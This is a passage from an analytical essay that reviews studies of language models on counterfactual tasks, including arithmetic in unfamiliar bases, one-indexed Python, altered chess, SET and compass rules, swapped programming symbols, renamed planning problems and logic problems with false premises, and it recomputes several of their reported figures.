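When the numbers being added went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 15 points in base 10, 24 in base 9 and 65 in base 16. Wu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of memorisation. They argue that longer sums shouldn't be much harder for a model that has memorised the answers, but that a model that has to work out the answers should do worse as the sums get longer.

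But a model can also lose accuracy because longer sums give it more chances to make a mistake. If it makes independent errors at the same rate in every column, its accuracy on four-digit sums should be about the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums, because there are twice as many columns. In base 9, this gives 14.9 percent (0.386 × 0.386), close to the 14.6 percent that GPT-4 scored. The steep decline in base 9 is therefore what we would expect from an unreliable method applied to more columns, and it provides no further evidence about memorised answers.

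The same estimate is too high for the other bases. It predicts 96 percent for base 10, where GPT-4 scored 83.4, and 36 percent for base 8, where GPT-4 scored 24.0. The gap is largest in the two bases that use letters as digits. The estimate predicts 32 percent for base 11 and 55 percent for base 16, but GPT-4 scored about 9 percent in both. Something besides accumulating slips must have made long sums with letter digits hard for GPT-4, but the scores don't show what it was.

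### Solved examples

Wu and colleagues also put solved two-digit sums into the prompt, with the working written out. This changed the results a great deal:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
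| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit base-8 sums was 60.2 percent when the prompt asked for steps, 82.3 percent when it asked for an immediate answer, and 97.3 percent when it included one solved sum. That single example almost closed the gap in base 8, and 16 examples closed it completely, so GPT-4 must already have had nearly everything it needed to add in base 8. The original drop of 38 points reflects how GPT-4 responded to a bare instruction more than what it was able to do.

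The improvement in base 9 is harder to interpret. A solved sum shows where to carry, and knowing where to carry is part of what the test was meant to measure. GPT-4 still had to apply the pattern to new digits, and with 16 examples it did so correctly 88.4 percent of the time. A student who needed that much help would have learned something about base 9 from the examples, and we couldn't easily tell how much they had understood beforehand.

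With 16 examples, the scores in bases 9, 11 and 16 were within two points of each other, so the advantage of the more common base 16 had disappeared. But a single example lowered the scores in bases 11 and 16 by 30.8 and 24.9 points. Wu and colleagues suspect that the letter digits were responsible, but they didn't test this. One solved sum may contain no letters, or only one of the six in base 16.

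They concluded that more examples were unlikely to remove the gap, because the improvement levels off as the number of examples approaches 16. This is convincing for base 9, which gained only 2.6 points between 8 and 16 examples. Base 11 gained 7.3 points and base 16 gained 5.2, so neither had clearly levelled off. They also thought that no prompt was likely to close the gap entirely, which was true of most of these bases but not of base 8.

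### Puzzles about unknown numerals

Later models have done better on small problems in other bases. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) used short puzzles in which unknown symbols stand for the digits of a number. They tested every base from 4 to 19 except 10, and wrote the symbols either as letters or as random strings. GPT-3.5 solved the puzzles for 7 of the 15 bases in each version. GPT-4 solved them for all 15 bases with random strings and for 13 with letters. GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, solved every puzzle in both versions.

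These puzzles test less than they might seem to. Here is one in base 9 that follows the template that Bhattacharya and colleagues print:

A B = 46

A C = 52

D B = 37

D C = ?

The numbers on the right are ordinary decimal numbers. If A is 5, B is 1, C is 7 and D is 4, then D C is four nines plus seven, or 43. But we can get this answer without working out the base or any of the digits. Changing A B to A C raises the value from 46 to 52, so changing D B to D C must also raise 37 by 6. This shortcut works in every base, and the puzzle involves no carrying. A perfect score therefore shows that the unusual numerals didn't confuse the model, but not that it could add in base 9.

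Bhattacharya and colleagues' main experiment is more informative about where the difficulty lies. Languages often leave the arithmetic in number words unstated. In English, "twenty-three" means 20 + 3 and "five hundred" means 5 × 100, with no word for "plus" or "times". In Birom, the word for 29 means 2 × 12 + 5. The researchers took ten puzzles about such number systems from competitions for school students and replaced the real words with invented symbols. Both reasoning models they tested struggled when the operations were left unstated. When the puzzles included the familiar signs + and ×, o1-mini solved nearly all of them, although many of the languages count in fives, sixes or twenties. Unfamiliar signs for the same operations helped much less.

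Ten puzzles is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the models had trouble mainly with discovering an unstated rule rather than with the unusual bases. Wu and colleagues had stated the base in their prompts, so their models only had to apply it consistently. A model could be good at discovering a rule but poor at applying it consistently, or the reverse.

### Reasoning models in base 7

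In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues published a much larger test in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, using eight open-weight reasoning models, whose trained values anyone can download. The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in bases 7 and 10. Each combination of base, operation and length had 50 problems, and each model attempted every problem 32 times. The prompt for base-7 addition said to carry 1 when the digits in a column add up to 7, a rule that Wu and colleagues had left their models to work out.

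In base-10 addition, every model solved every problem at least once in 32 attempts, even with ten-digit numbers. In base-7 multiplication, the models left an average of 40 percent of the problems unsolved, and more than half in 33 of the 80 combinations of model and length.

The difference between 0 and 40 percent reflects a change in operation as well as base. Adding two ten-digit numbers by hand involves ten columns, while multiplying them involves 100 single-digit multiplications, followed by many additions. Base-10 multiplication is a fairer comparison for base-7 multiplication, and it left a smaller share of problems unsolved on average. The base therefore mattered, but less than the contrast with addition suggests.

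Even the tasks in that comparison aren't equally hard. People multiply in base 10 using a times table they learned by heart, and nobody learns one for base 7. To multiply 35 by 4 in base 7, we start with 5 × 4, which is twenty, or two sevens and six, so we write 6 and carry 2. Then 3 × 4 is twelve, and adding the carried 2 makes fourteen, or exactly two sevens, so we write 0 and carry 2. The answer is 206. Someone who fully understands this will still be slower and make more mistakes in base 7, because they have to convert each product to base 7.

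Counting a problem as solved after one success in 32 attempts also hides how unreliable a model is. These are some of the results in base 7:

| Model | Problem | Solved at first attempt (%) | Solved within 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Addition, 3 digits | 8 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Multiplication, 4 digits | 0 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Multiplication, 6 digits | 14 | 84 |
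| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Multiplication, 7 or more digits | 0 | 0 |

The model in the first row eventually solved almost every addition problem, but most of its individual attempts were wrong. Repetition alone can produce this result. If every attempt at every problem had an 8 percent chance of success, 32 attempts would solve about 93 percent of the problems (1 − 0.92³²). The same calculation for the 14B model predicts 99 percent, well above the actual 84 percent, so some problems must have been much harder for it than others.

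A model may fail at long multiplication in base 7 for reasons other than misunderstanding the base. The 7B model left 6 percent of three-digit multiplication problems unsolved, but 74 percent of four-digit ones. A model that didn't know how to carry at seven should have failed at three digits too. The length of the working is a likelier cause. Liu and colleagues stopped each attempt at 10,240 tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time, and attempts at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391. Many attempts at the longer problems probably reached the limit before the model answered. Length isn't the whole explanation, though, because on short base-7 multiplication problems the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, did not get steadily worse as problem length increased.

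All eight models are well behind the strongest systems of 2026, so their failures don't set a limit on what current systems can do.

### How an answer begins

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, gave the prompt from the 2023 study to small reasoning models trained on the output of larger ones. They found that these models sometimes work straight through to an answer and sometimes stop to check their work and go back. The first word of the reasoning often determines which they do. Making the reasoning begin with a word such as "Okay" usually led to longer reasoning with more checks. On sums in unusual bases, this improved performance by up to 60 percent compared with letting the model choose its own opening.

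Two printed answers show an 8-billion-parameter model adding 66 and 50 in base 7. In the default answer, the model added the left column correctly. It said that 6 + 5 is eleven, which is one seven and four, so it should write 4 and carry 1. That makes the answer 146, but the model gave 116, the sum in base 10. Its final explanation repeated the correct column and again ended with 116.

When its reasoning began with "Okay", the same model converted the numbers to decimal (48 and 35), added them to get 83 and converted the sum back to base 7, which gave 146. It then added the original numbers column by column in base 7, got 146 again and noted that the results matched.

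The model's written steps show that it could do the essential calculation, although they don't prove that those steps produced its answer, 116. If we had only the answer, we would probably conclude that the model had carried at ten because it didn't grasp how base 7 works. The mistake looks more like the habit that the water-jar experiment produced. In this case, the argument from a drop in performance to a lack of understanding fails at the premise that nothing else interferes with performance.

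More checking doesn't always improve a model's answer. When Nguyen and colleagues asked a smaller model for the capital of Greece, it correctly answered Athens if its reasoning began with "The", but reasoning that began with "Okay" led it to answer Thessaloniki.

### Sums disguised as sentences

Renaming the digits doesn't change a sum, so a model that understands addition should cope as long as it keeps track of the new symbols. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, made this harder by choosing symbols with a misleading meaning. One prompt says that "what" stands for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, "capital" for 2, "of" for 5 and "France" for the plus sign, and continues in this way for the other symbols. It then asks for the result of this calculation:

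what is the capital of France , answer in one word

This decodes to 34825 + 6071, so the answer is 40896. A model that answers "Paris" has responded to the sentence instead of doing the sum.

De Leeuw and colleagues tested five sums at several levels of disguise. The symbols could be meaningless strings of letters, unrelated words, words that formed a statement, or words that formed a request. They ran each level ten times on four models. The two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, always recognised the sum. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, sometimes didn't. o1 answered the sentence instead of the sum, but only when the words formed a request. R1 failed most often and sometimes seemed confused, for example by stopping without an answer.

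De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that misleading words can significantly worsen reasoning models' performance on very simple tasks, and that long chains of thought may strengthen the influence of familiar word patterns. They think their findings undermine the common habit of attributing reasoning to language models. The failures to recognise the sum don't support such a broad conclusion. When the symbols didn't form a request, the four models together failed to recognise it only about 1 percent of the time. The prompts that caused most trouble also contained what looked like a second instruction, "answer in one word", after the instruction to calculate. Following the wrong instruction is a mistake, but it isn't a mistake about how a sum depends on its digits.

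### Number codes inside the network

A network's internal values can show whether base 10 is built into the way it handles numbers. Levy and Geva recorded these values while Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B processed ordinary decimal numbers up to 2,000, then trained simple decoders, called probes, to recover each digit from them. A probe for base *b* places the digit *t* at the point (cos 2π*t*/*b*, sin 2π*t*/*b*), like an hour on a clock with *b* hours. On numbers not used in training, the base-10 probes recovered all the digits about 91 percent of the time for Llama and 92 percent for Mistral. Probes for most other bases rarely exceeded 20 percent, and a probe for the whole number at once succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. Llama's mistakes also fit a code made of separate digits. When it added several numbers, about 80 percent of its wrong answers had just one wrong digit, which was often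 not the last. To test whether Llama uses this code, they shifted one digit's position on the clock by five places and had the model add 0 to the number. It gave the intended number only 10 to 15 percent of the time, though about half the results were close, so the code seems to affect the answer but may not be the only one that does. A ten-hour clock returns to 0 after 9, which suits carrying at ten, so adding in base 9 might require an extra correction. Levy and Geva studied only ordinary decimal numbers, so their results don't show whether these networks can make that correction when a prompt specifies another base.

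## Modified rules in programs, games, music and space

GPT-4 also did worse on the other tasks that Wu and colleagues altered, which suggests that its trouble with unusual number bases isn't peculiar to arithmetic. The table shows its accuracy with chain of thought, the drop in percentage points, and its accuracy on the comprehension check under the altered conditions.

| Task | Default (%) | Altered (%) | Drop | Check (%) |
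|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what a program prints | 73.5 | 24.8 | 48.7 | 90.9 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | 87.8 | 53.6 | 34.2 | 100 |
| Complete a trio of cards in SET | 100 | 61 | 39 | 96 |
| Locate objects after a half-turn of the compass | 98 | 9 | 89 | 100 |
| Find the main subject and verb | 76 | 68.6 | 7.4 | 97 |
| Finger a guitar chord | 42.5 | 17.3 | 25.2 | 100 |
| Find a note of a melody | 64.3 | 44.9 | 19.4 | 94.3 |
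| Draw an object by writing code | 86 | 50 | 36 | 91 |

The scores on the altered sentence, guitar chord and drawing tasks are averages over several versions. GPT-4 passed nearly all the checks, so it had usually registered the new condition. The errors it then made differ from task to task.

### Programs that count from one

ThonPy is Python with list items numbered from 1 instead of 0. One program that GPT-4 had to work through adds up the even numbers at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on in a list, stopping before the position whose number equals the list's length. The table shows the results for three lists.

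| List | Positions read | Items found in Python | Output | Items found in ThonPy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 88 | 1 | 88 | 88 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 2, 122 | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 7, 122 | 122 | 4, 6, 2 | 12 |
| 4, 0, 6, 7 | 1, 3 | 0, 7 | 0 | 4, 6 | 10 |

The obvious mistake is to note that the language is ThonPy but still look items up as usual, which gives 88, 122 and 0. A model could also go wrong by answering from the program's intended purpose, which the program no longer fulfills under the new numbering. Wu and colleagues therefore deleted each program's description and gave its function an uninformative name.

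GPT-4 got 9 percent of the comprehension check wrong, though its tasks were very short, such as looking up one item or listing a range of numbers. A program may need many such steps, so the errors can add up. If they were independent, about eleven steps would lower GPT-4's accuracy from 73.5 to 25 percent (0.909¹¹ is about 0.35). A long loop can easily need that many steps, but the lists in the table need only a few. These errors probably explain part of the drop, and a larger part in longer programs.

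Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write programs, this time without chain of thought. On 53 problems where the standard Python solution fails in ThonPy, its single-attempt success rate fell from 82.5 to 40.5 percent. On all 164 problems it fell from 87.4 to 68.2 percent. These figures imply a fall from about 90 to 81 percent on the other 111 problems, even though their standard solutions work unchanged in ThonPy. Some of GPT-4's own solutions may have relied on numbering where the standard ones didn't. It may also have adjusted programs that needed no adjusting, which would be a failure to see where the new rule makes no difference.

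### Chess and SET

In the chess task, GPT-4 always named the new starting squares of the knights and bishops correctly, but its accuracy in judging openings fell to 53.6 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

GPT-4's score is hard to interpret because it fits both guessing and continued use of the ordinary board, and only the latter would be recitation. Half of the openings were legal from the new position, and Wu and colleagues chose these to be illegal from the usual one. The other half were illegal from the new position, but at least one of them is illegal from the usual one too. In this printed example, after each side has advanced a pawn, White moves the knight on f1 to e2 and Black moves a knight to c5. A knight can't move one square diagonally, and neither black knight can reach c5. An ordinary board has no knight on f1, and Black's knights can't reach c5 there either. If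 this example is typical of the illegal openings, a model that kept using the ordinary board would call nearly every opening illegal and score about 50 percent.

A chess program can also carry habits over to a new starting position. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a network trained on chess, not a general language model, on boards from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. About three quarters of the network's first moves advanced the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares. Stockfish, a leading chess program, chose those moves just over a quarter of the time. The network's moves are legal and may be good, so they show a preference for familiar openings but not a misunderstanding of the game.

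In SET, each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number of symbols. Suppose one card shows two open green ovals and another shows one solid green diamond. These cards match in colour but differ in shape and shading, so the third card must show green striped squiggles. Under the usual rule it must also have three symbols, so that the numbers are all different. Under the altered rule the numbers can't be all the same or all different, so the third card must have one symbol or two.

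GPT-4 never made a mistake under the usual rule. Under the altered rule, it found the right card 21 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 61 percent of the time when it first worked through the attributes with chain of thought. The altered task is slightly longer, because the new rule always leaves two possible numbers and the model has to check which of the two cards is on the table. But looking for one extra card seems too little to explain a drop of 39 points with chain of thought, let alone 79 points without it.

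### Turning the compass

In the spatial task, the prompt describes a room with, for example, a microwave on the south side, a fridge on the west and a coffee machine on the north. It also defines each direction by a pair of numbers, and the model has to give coordinates for the objects. By default north is (0, −1), which points to the top of the screen, since most image software measures vertical position downwards from the top. After a half-turn, north is (0, 1), and the coffee machine belongs at the bottom of the screen. West and east also swap, so the fridge moves from the left to the right.

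An answer counts as right only if all three objects are in the correct positions relative to one another. Guessing achieves this about 17 percent of the time. These are the results with chain of thought, in percent:

| Directions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98 | 82 | 85 | 84 |
| North and south swapped | 71 | 66 | 50 | 95 |
| East and west swapped | 23 | 36 | 71 | 80 |
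| Turned by 90 degrees | 24 | 27 | 30 | 38 |
| Turned by 180 degrees | 9 | 29 | 49 | 91 |
| Turned by 270 degrees | 13 | 22 | 11 | 38 |
| Shuffled | 13 | 22 | 39 | 54 |

GPT-4 did worse than chance after the half-turn, so it wasn't guessing. It placed 36 percent of the individual objects correctly. A model that kept the usual directions would get every object wrong, and one that reversed only north and south would get about half the objects right but never all three in the same room. A mixture of these two mistakes would fit both scores. GPT-4 also had to write out the new directions in each answer, and it always did so correctly but didn't use them consistently to place the objects.

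PaLM-2 did *better* after the half-turn than before it. PaLM-2 was usually among the weaker models in the study, so its score shows that the half-turn isn't especially difficult. That makes it harder to blame difficulty for GPT-4's collapse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have trained on different data. They also note that some plotting software counts upwards from the bottom, which could explain why swapping north and south usually lowered scores the least. It doesn't explain PaLM-2's success with the half-turn, which also reverses east and west. PaLM-2 handled reversed directions in general and did poorly mainly when a quarter-turn made north and south run from side to side. This looks like a limited ability to apply new directions, which a single score for "altered directions" would have hidden.

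### Sentences, tunes and drawings

GPT-4 had the least trouble with sentences whose word order was changed. In an imaginary English that puts the verb first, then the object, then the subject, one sentence begins "had just opened its doors japan". GPT-4 identified the main subject and verb in 66 to 70 percent of the reordered sentences, depending on the order, compared with 76 percent in normal English. The drop was about three times as large when GPT-4 answered without chain of thought, from 88 percent in normal English to between 63 and 68 percent in the other orders. Claude did slightly better on all five unusual orders than on normal English, with or without chain of thought. The test had only 100 sentences, so Claude's smallest advantages mean little.

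Of the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best in drop-D, where it got 25.8 percent of chords right, compared with 42.5 percent in standard tuning. Wu and colleagues attribute this to drop-D being popular, an explanation they also gave for bases 8 and 16. The evidence is weaker here, because GPT-4 got only two fewer of the 120 chords right (24.2 percent) in an uncommon tuning that raises the A string to B. It scored lowest, at 10 percent, in the tuning that changed two strings.

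To find a note of a melody in a new key, a musician may remember it in the familiar key and then shift it. The second note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" is C in C major, so it is D flat in D flat major. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this extra step makes the altered task longer. If GPT-4 worked this way, its scores imply that it correctly shifted about seven in ten of the notes it had remembered correctly. Claude and PaLM-2 showed no drop on the melodies with chain of thought, but only because they found at most about a fifth of the notes in any key.

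In the drawing task, GPT-4 wrote code to draw 100 objects upright, upside down, or turned by 90 or 180 degrees, without using the language's built-in rotation commands. Human judges checked whether each drawing showed the right object and, if the object has a usual way up, as a house does, whether it was the right way round. When GPT-4 had to turn the objects by 90 degrees, success fell from 93 to 21 percent for objects with a usual way up, but only from 76 to 70 percent for those without one. Most of the difficulty with this turn therefore came from turning the object rather than drawing it. When the drawings had to be upside down, success also fell by 18 points for objects with no usual way up. Wu and colleagues noticed that the altered drawings were often simpler or cruder, so the instruction seems to have affected the drawing as well.

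### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Later researchers have changed the rules of programming languages much more thoroughly. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a model a short program and formal rules that define what every symbol in it does. The model then has to give the final values of the variables. The programs are in C\*, a small language based on C, and there are two altered versions of the rules.

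One version swaps the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + subtracts, − adds, and < means "greater than". Take a program that starts with *i* = 5 and contains this loop:

```
while (i < 3) { i = i + 1; }
```

Normally the loop never runs, because 5 isn't less than 3, and *i* stays at 5. After the swap, the loop runs as long as *i* is greater than 3 and subtracts 1 from *i* each time, so *i* ends at 3. The other version replaces the symbols with rare characters from the Caucasian Albanian script but keeps the usual meanings, so a program looks very strange but gives the same result.

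Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the formal notation by having them match rules to plain English descriptions. Most models were nearly perfect. The programs then came with either a coarser set of rules, which covers larger chunks of a program, or a finer set, which breaks everything into single steps. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six models on 162 programs adapted from human-written ones.

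| Model | Coarse rules: usual | Coarse rules: new symbols | Coarse rules: swapped | Fine rules: usual | Fine rules: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (chain of thought) | 78 | 38 | 2 | 65 | 3 |
| DS-Qwen 32B (from DeepSeek) | 93 | 72 | 21 | 95 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 82 | 71 | 98 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 | 100 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 98 |

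Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with swapped symbols than with new ones. A plus sign already has a meaning that could interfere, unlike an unfamiliar character. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on associations from training instead of following the rules in the prompt, and this seems right for most of these models.

With the swapped symbols, however, QwQ-32B got 71 percent right under the coarse rules and 7 percent under the fine ones, although the programs and the new meanings were the same. If it simply couldn't treat + as subtraction, it should have failed in both cases. The size of its drop, 27 points under the coarse rules and 91 under the fine ones, depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the instructions.

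On programs with a median length of 19 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 3 points when the symbols were swapped, so at least one model from 2025 could set aside the usual meanings. On randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its accuracy was 69 percent under the usual coarse rules, 49 percent with new symbols and 26 percent with swapped ones. A system that follows a rule correctly in a short program has presumably grasped it. In a long program, it has many more chances to lose track or fall back on the usual meaning, and the final score doesn't separate these errors.

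*Code over Words* (2026) describes a similar habit, which it calls "semantic inertia", in games whose rules change while the board looks the same. Its remedy is to train a model on pairs of identical boards with contradictory rules, so that it has to write different code for each. A separate planning program then uses the code to choose moves. Because the boards match, the model can get both right only if its answer depends on the rules. Such pairs would also be useful in a test.

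### Languages and games without a close counterpart

The altered conditions in *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) are far more extreme than those in ThonPy. It has 80 programming problems for a model to solve either in an ordinary language or in one of five "esoteric" languages, which their inventors made awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands, and its only arithmetic is to add or subtract 1. A Whitespace program contains only spaces, tabs and line breaks. A Shakespeare program is written as the dialogue of a play.

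The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. The highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2 percent, or nine problems, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid. GPT-5.4 had the full documentation and up to five rounds to correct its program after seeing the errors. No model solved any problems in Whitespace. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

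Sharma and Chopra attribute the 89-point gap largely to a lack of training text. They use the number of public GitHub repositories as a rough measure of how much text exists.

| Language | Collections on GitHub | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 |

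Among the five esoteric languages, the scores don't follow this measure. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has far fewer collections than Brainfuck, and worst in Whitespace, which has more than Befunge-98. The scores differ by only a few problems, but they suggest that a language's design matters as well as its rarity. An experienced Python programmer would also need a long time to write even a simple sorting program in Brainfuck. These results show that current models can't turn a general method into code in every language they have the manual for. They are weaker evidence than the ThonPy results about whether a model's method depends on Python's conventions.

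Some tests have no familiar version. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a chess-like game in which the model has to infer how each of eight kinds of piece moves. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, similarly measures how well a system learns rules it hasn't been told. Because ARC-AGI-3 has no ordinary counterpart, its scores can't show how much performance drops when familiar rules are changed.

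### Planning with renamed actions

Planning problems allow a much closer match between the two versions. In Blocksworld, a standard example, the task is to rearrange blocks into given stacks by picking them up, putting them down, stacking them and unstacking them. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with different words. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses twenty sets of names. In one, the four actions become attack, succumb, overcome and feast, and facts about the blocks become words such as province, harmony and pain. Another uses nonsense like "tltezi" and "jchntg". A third uses release, grasp, separate and combine, and each word apparently stands for its opposite, so this set is closer to a swapped plus sign than to a neutral new name.

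Renaming changes neither the possible moves nor the shortest solution. It doesn't affect a planning program that works only with the formal structure, and a person with a list matching the new names to the old ones could carry on as before. So if a model does worse after the renaming, it isn't because the problem takes more steps or has more possibilities to consider.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the terms in Blocksworld problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 percent with the usual terms to 40 percent when all of them had been renamed. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more actions that broke the rules and more that weren't in the required form. The errors in form may only reflect trouble copying odd names, so part of the fall could have little to do with planning.

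*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and delivering packages by truck. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. In the altered version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects. A program checked every plan.

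| System | Solved with usual names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planning program) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1's score fell by 5.6 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 3.9. The drops are similar in size, but GPT-4.1 fell to zero, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94 percent of its original score and nearly matched a prize-winning planning program. Within a single domain, a model sometimes solved more problems with random names. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of 45 problems with the original names and 39 with random ones.

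Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised the familiar puzzle behind the random names in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never in the other four. With random names, it solved 97 problems instead of 104 in the domains it recognised and 134 instead of 141 in the others, a loss of seven in each group. If its scores had depended on recognising the puzzle, the loss should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

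Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially longer chains of thought when the names were random, and some reached the 65,536-token limit. On those problems, it may have failed because it ran out of tokens before it finished planning.

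## Changed premises in logic, stories and familiar problems

Renaming the actions in a planning problem changes how it looks but not how to solve it. False premises do much the same to a logic problem. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, so it can be valid even if every statement in it is false. Wu and colleagues illustrate their logic task with an example of this kind:

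All corgis are reptiles.

All reptiles are plants.

So all corgis are plants.

If all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, then all corgis are plants. In set notation, *A* ⊆ *B* and *B* ⊆ *C* imply *A* ⊆ *C*, whatever the letters stand for. Changing "reptiles" to "mammals" and "plants" to "animals" makes all three statements true without changing the reasoning.

In principle, a false premise makes a cleaner test than an unusual number base. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10, but both versions of the corgi argument have two premises and require one step of reasoning.

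### Belief against logic

In practice, people find it hard to ignore the facts. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked students to judge whether conclusions followed from premises. One of their problems had these two premises:

No addictive things are inexpensive.

Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the inexpensive ones can't be. This conclusion is valid but hard to believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although that is obviously true. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises would still hold, but every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

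Across three experiments, the students accepted these percentages of conclusions:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89 | 56 |
| Invalid argument | 71 | 10 |

The students' answers depended on logic as well as belief, since they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones in both columns. But they were right about 90 percent of the time when belief and logic agreed, and only about 43 percent when the two conflicted.

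In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in language models, which reasoned more accurately when the content of a problem supported the logical answer. They also used problems with nonsense words, about which nobody has beliefs. These problems help to separate two effects that a comparison between true and false premises alone would measure together. True premises may help a model that reasons poorly, and false ones may mislead a model that would otherwise reason well.

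### Rewritten logic problems

Wu and colleagues took their logic problems from FOLIO, a collection in everyday English whose premises mostly fit common sense. One of the researchers rewrote the premises of 81 problems by hand to make them false, and another checked the results. The prompt told the model to assume no other common sense or world knowledge, and asked whether the conclusion was necessarily true, necessarily false or neither. These are the results with chain of thought, in percent:

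| Model | Original premises | Rewritten premises | Drop | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8 | 82.7 | 16.1 | 97.4 |
| PaLM-2 | 88.9 | 74.1 | 14.8 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.4 | 42.0 | 23.4 | 90.3 |
| Claude | 40.7 | 17.3 | 23.4 | 55.2 |

In the comprehension check, the models had to choose between the original premise and the rewritten one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Claude scored barely above that, so its low score on the rewritten problems may have little to do with logic. GPT-4 nearly always accepted the false premise in the check, but it still got 13 more of the 81 problems wrong after they were rewritten.

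For the original problems, Wu and colleagues chose those whose premises GPT-4 judged true and whose correct answers matched its judgment of the conclusion. GPT-4 could therefore have solved nearly all of them by ignoring the premises and repeating that judgment. Its 98.8 percent score is thus little evidence of logical ability, and part of the drop on the altered problems may come from losing this shortcut rather than from the false premises impairing its reasoning.

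GPT-4 must have followed the premises most of the time to score 82.7 percent. Guessing among three possible answers would score about 33 percent, and a model that judged conclusions by how believable they were would get ones like "all corgis are plants" wrong.

Wu and colleagues also looked for belief effects in problems that they hadn't rewritten, using all 1,204 in the collection. They asked each model whether it considered each premise and conclusion true, false or uncertain. Then they used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to predict when the model would be right:

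ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₅*x*₅

Here *p* is the probability that the model solves a problem. The five *x*'s are the number of premises, the shares that the model considers true, false and uncertain, and whether its belief about the conclusion matches the right answer. A positive *b* means that *p* rises with the corresponding *x*. If the model used only logic, the coefficients for its beliefs would be zero.

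All four models did better when they judged more of the premises true and when their judgment of the conclusion matched the right answer. They did worse when they judged more premises false or uncertain. Most of these effects were statistically significant, but they are only correlations. An uncertain premise, such as one about whether a certain John cooks popular meals, may come from a problem that is harder for other reasons. The 81 rewritten problems mostly avoid this weakness because each is paired with its original. Since the two methods agree, it seems safe to conclude that belief affected these models' answers.

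### Stories with one detail changed

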